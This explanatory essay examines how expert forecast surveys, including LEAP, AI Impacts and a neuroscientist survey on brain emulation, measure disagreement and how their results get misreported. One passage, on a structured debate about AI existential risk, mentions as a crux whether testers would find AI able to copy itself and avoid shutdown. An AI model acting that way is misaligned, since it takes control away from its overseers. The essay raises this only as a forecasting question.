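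In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation among experts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement, across all the questions that let forecasters express their uncertainty. For example, when experts forecast the share of new US drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, a quarter gave a best guess of 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more. The typical expert's own uncertainty covered a similar range, with a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 10% and a one-in-four chance that it would be above 43%.

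Anyone who consults a single expert will miss the disagreement among experts, even if that expert is honest about being unsure. If half the variance in the group's combined forecast comes from disagreement and half from each expert's own uncertainty, a typical expert's standard deviation is only about 70% of the whole group's.

How much of the variation in forecasts comes from uncertainty also depends on the year being forecast. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist, uncertainty made up 65% of the variation for 2025 but 53% for 2030. For drug sales, uncertainty rose from 41% of the variation for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

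To calculate these shares, Murphy and colleagues had to fit a curve to the three figures each expert gave, and they warn that the result depends on assumptions about extreme outcomes. Those assumptions could matter a great deal for life extension. Suppose Dora thinks there is an 80% chance that life expectancy will be about 88 in 2100, and a 20% chance that a treatment for ageing will raise it to 150. Her median and both of her quartiles would be close to 88, so a smooth curve through them would give 150 almost no chance. Yet her mean forecast is about 100. Her answers would reflect the possible treatment only if the survey also asked for the life expectancy she thinks has just a 10% chance of being exceeded.

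### When hardly anyone gave the middle answer

The neuroscientists who estimated how likely a preserved brain was to keep readable memories gave a median answer of 41%, but their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. When answers have two peaks, the median may describe hardly anyone's view.

The median can also be very unstable. Suppose 51 people say 10% and 50 say 75%. The median is 10%, but if one person switches from 10% to 75%, it jumps to 75%. The mean is steadier, moving only from 42.2% to 42.8%, but nobody in the group believes anything close to it.

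Quartiles of 10% and 75% show that a group is far from agreement, but not whether it has two camps. A group with two camps could have the same quartiles as one in which the middle half of the answers is spread evenly between 10% and 75%.

A histogram, which shows how many people gave answers in each range, would show the difference. People tend to choose round numbers such as 10%, 50% and 75%, so narrow bars can produce peaks that reflect only this habit, while wide bars can merge two real groups.

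Researchers can use a test such as the dip test to check whether separate peaks in the answers could be due to chance. The dip test finds the single-peaked distribution that best matches the answers and measures the largest gap between the two. Researchers then simulate many samples from a distribution without separate peaks and count how often a gap that large appears by chance. The test can easily miss two real camps when there are only a few dozen respondents, and rounded answers can register as a second peak when there are thousands.

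Even clear peaks in the histogram would not show why experts' answers cluster. Some neuroscientists may think that memories depend on molecules a preserved brain loses. Others may have the same theory of memory but a different idea of what counts as "decoding" a memory. The histogram would look the same in both cases, so researchers would also have to ask respondents for their reasons.

### How wording changes forecasts

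*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the forecasts in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of AI doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the gap was 56 years.

The survey asked the two questions slightly differently, which may explain some of the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then think of a job that machines would take over especially late. This may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid.

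Grace and colleagues also tested a subtler change in wording by randomly splitting the sample in half. One half estimated the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. The other half estimated the chance that this would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Because the split was random, the wording almost certainly caused the difference.

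These effects are larger than the survey's best-known result, a 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 in the forecast for tasks. The drop is still good evidence that researchers had become more optimistic about AI's progress, because both surveys used both wordings. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Surveys like this are a more reliable guide to which way opinion is moving than to the date.

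The neuroscientists who put human brain emulation at about 2125 were asked to name the years by which it would reach fixed probabilities. AI researchers gave earlier dates when asked this way than when asked for the probability of an event by a fixed year. If neuroscientists respond the same way, they would have seemed more sceptical had the survey asked for the chance of emulation by 2045 or 2100.

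In the survey of AI researchers, a more precise average can also easily be mistaken for closer agreement. The band around the average forecast on the graph is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, but only because about four times as many people took part. Grace and colleagues point out that the narrower band doesn't mean individual predictions had converged.

### The disputed LEAP question

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its LEAP panel what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress up to then. The average answer was 23%. In November 2025 the institute reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, although the survey had not asked for that probability.

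Within days, a reader named Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of its results, using an election as an analogy. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Her chance could easily be 70% or 90%.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed that the LEAP report had mixed up three questions. Panellists predicted what percentage of people would pick "rapid". A footnote described their answers as the chance that the panel would pick "rapid", and the main text presented them as the chance that progress would be rapid.

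The answers to these questions can be far apart. Adapting an example of titotal's, suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores her. It is the mean, 36%, if the institute penalises squared error, as titotal says it did, and the median, 20%, if it penalises absolute error. Very few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and one superforecaster who took part admitted misreading the question. Some people probably answered one question and some another, so we can't recover the panel's real view of rapid progress from the 23%.

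The institute corrected the report in several places. The report now says the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress matches the rapid scenario. The institute told titotal that it had asked the question that way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but it can count the panel's votes and so reward accurate forecasts. It added that the problem did not affect the report's main findings.

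Using a panel's vote to score a question is sensible when the question has no objective answer, but people's answers then reflect their beliefs about the panel as well as about AI. titotal suggests asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, and asking separately how they think the panel will vote.

Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied in a personal capacity that panellists only had to choose the best match, which would still be "slow" if progress fell short of that scenario. This answers the logical objection, but a list of options can also affect what people regard as normal, and nobody can tell from the panellists' answers whether this list did.

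Most of this dispute doesn't affect LEAP's life expectancy forecasts. LEAP told panellists to assume slow progress for the forecast of 85 and rapid progress for the forecast of 95, so neither figure depends on how likely those scenarios are. The 23% matters only for combining the two figures into a single forecast.

### Finding the source of a dispute

Two people with different forecasts for 2100 may disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive, what it could do for medicine, or both. Conditional forecasts, in which people assume a particular future, can separate these disagreements.

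Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used them to study disagreement about the US economy. Their experts were economists, employees of AI companies and AI policy researchers. Each person gave the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth both overall and for each scenario. Karger and colleagues applied the variance formula twice, once to the scenarios and once to the forecasters. For growth in 2050, the variation came from:

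| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Each expert's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 69% |
| Disagreement between experts about growth in a given scenario | 26% |
| Each expert's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4% |
| Disagreement between experts about whether progress will be rapid | 0.3% |

Almost all the disagreement was therefore about what capable AI would do to the economy rather than whether it would arrive by 2030. The same was true of disagreement about the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050.

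The experts disagreed about AI despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress anywhere from 5% to 20%. But the median expert expected growth of 4% a year with rapid progress and 2.9% overall, so moving from 5% to 20% would typically change a growth forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points. People can disagree strongly about whether something will happen without the disagreement affecting their forecasts much, as long as they think the event would make little difference.

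With life extension, some people think superintelligence would make an enormous difference, so the result could be quite unlike the economists'. Consider two invented forecasters of life expectancy in 2100:

| | Chance of superintelligence by 2050 | Life expectancy with it | Life expectancy without it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90% | 150 | 88 | 143.8 |
| Tom | 20% | 95 | 88 | 89.4 |

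Tom's forecast is 54 years lower than Nadia's. It would rise by five years if he accepted only her view of when superintelligence will arrive, and by eleven if he accepted only her view of what superintelligence would do for lifespans. The other 38 years of the gap would close only if he accepted both views, so it makes little sense to ask which disagreement is the main one.

Another method is to have the two sides look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100. Eleven were "concerned" specialists, many of whom came through the effective altruism movement. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

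For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. From start to end, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

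Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow a typical gap between the two sides by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The gap was hard to narrow partly because the two sides wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the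 sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The dispute over brain emulation may be similar, since most of the surveyed neuroscientists disagree with Kurzweil more about when it will happen than about whether it will.

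In *Roots of Disagreement*, 22 thoughtful people argued for weeks and hardly changed their views. The study can't show what experts in general believe about AI, because the institute chose participants whose views were far apart. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. A demographer and a futurist may differ in the same way about Kurzweil's "bridges", so a better explanation of nanorobots probably wouldn't bring their views closer.

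Someone looking for cruxes about uploading could start with two neuroscientists who give a 75% and a 10% chance that a brain's structure is enough for an emulation. Before anyone tries to predict the young zebrafish's recorded brain activity from its wiring, each could write down how the result would affect them. With invented numbers, the answers might be:

| | Chance now | Chance that the prediction succeeds | Chance after success | Chance after failure |
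|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 75% | 75% | 85% | 45% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

In each row, the estimates after success and failure, weighted by how likely the person thinks each result is, must average to their current estimate, because anyone who expects evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction should already have changed it. For the optimist, 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 45% = 75%, and the sceptic's figures likewise average 10%. The gap of 65 points would shrink to 55 after a success and 40 after a failure, which would make this a far better crux than the one about METR. But if the sceptic wrote that success would raise her estimate only from 10% to 12%, because she thinks a fish's reflexes aren't evidence about human memory, both would know before the experiment that it could not persuade her.

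### Reporting a split accurately

The survey of neuroscientists found a median estimate of about 40% for the chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for an emulation. BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain* quotes a correct summary of this result, but then misreports the estimate as a share of respondents: "40 percent of the neuroscientists also predicted uploading and digitizing a person's brain".

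A median of 40% means that at least half the neuroscientists answered 40% or lower. The share who thought an emulation more likely than not could therefore be anywhere from none, if everyone answered 40%, to almost half, if nearly half answered 95%. BroBible also writes that the prediction included the person's consciousness, which the survey did not ask about.

BroBible reported a probability as a percentage of people, and the first version of the LEAP report made the reverse mistake. Even professional forecasters can confuse the two, so journalists working from a press release will too.

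Summaries written by the people who ran the survey also lose detail. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post about a later LEAP survey differed greatly from the full report. The subject was whether AI will soon forecast better than the best humans, so the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

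The phrase "the median expert" is misleading because it sounds like one person. In LEAP's reports it means the middle answer to each question, which may come from a different panellist each time. The expert with the middle forecast for AI's arrival might have an extreme one for life expectancy. Combining several medians can therefore produce a set of beliefs that nobody on the panel holds.

An accurate description of a split among experts covers five things:

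1. Who answered. When LEAP put a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey to its own panel in February 2026, the median expert gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, against 10% in the original sample. LEAP has a smaller share of economists, but its economists also said 20%, so a person's field is not the whole explanation.
2. What they answered, as close to the original words as possible. "Uploading", "emulation" and "decoding a memory" are not interchangeable, and neither are tasks and occupations.
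3. How far apart the answers were, and how sure each person was. Quartiles are the minimum, and if the answers have two peaks, readers need to know where both are.
4. What they had to assume. A life expectancy of 95 "if AI progress is rapid" is not a prediction that people will live to 95.
5. Whether they are experts on that question. LEAP's panellists are mostly not experts on ageing, and a neuroscientist has no special authority on whether an upload would be the same person.

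A report that follows these rules needs to be only a little longer than a headline. BroBible could have written: "In a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, the median estimate was a 41% chance that an animal's brain, preserved under ideal conditions, would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some of its memories. Many answers were near 10% and many were near 75%. Only 33 respondents had published research on how the brain stores memories, and the survey did not ask whether a copied brain would be conscious."
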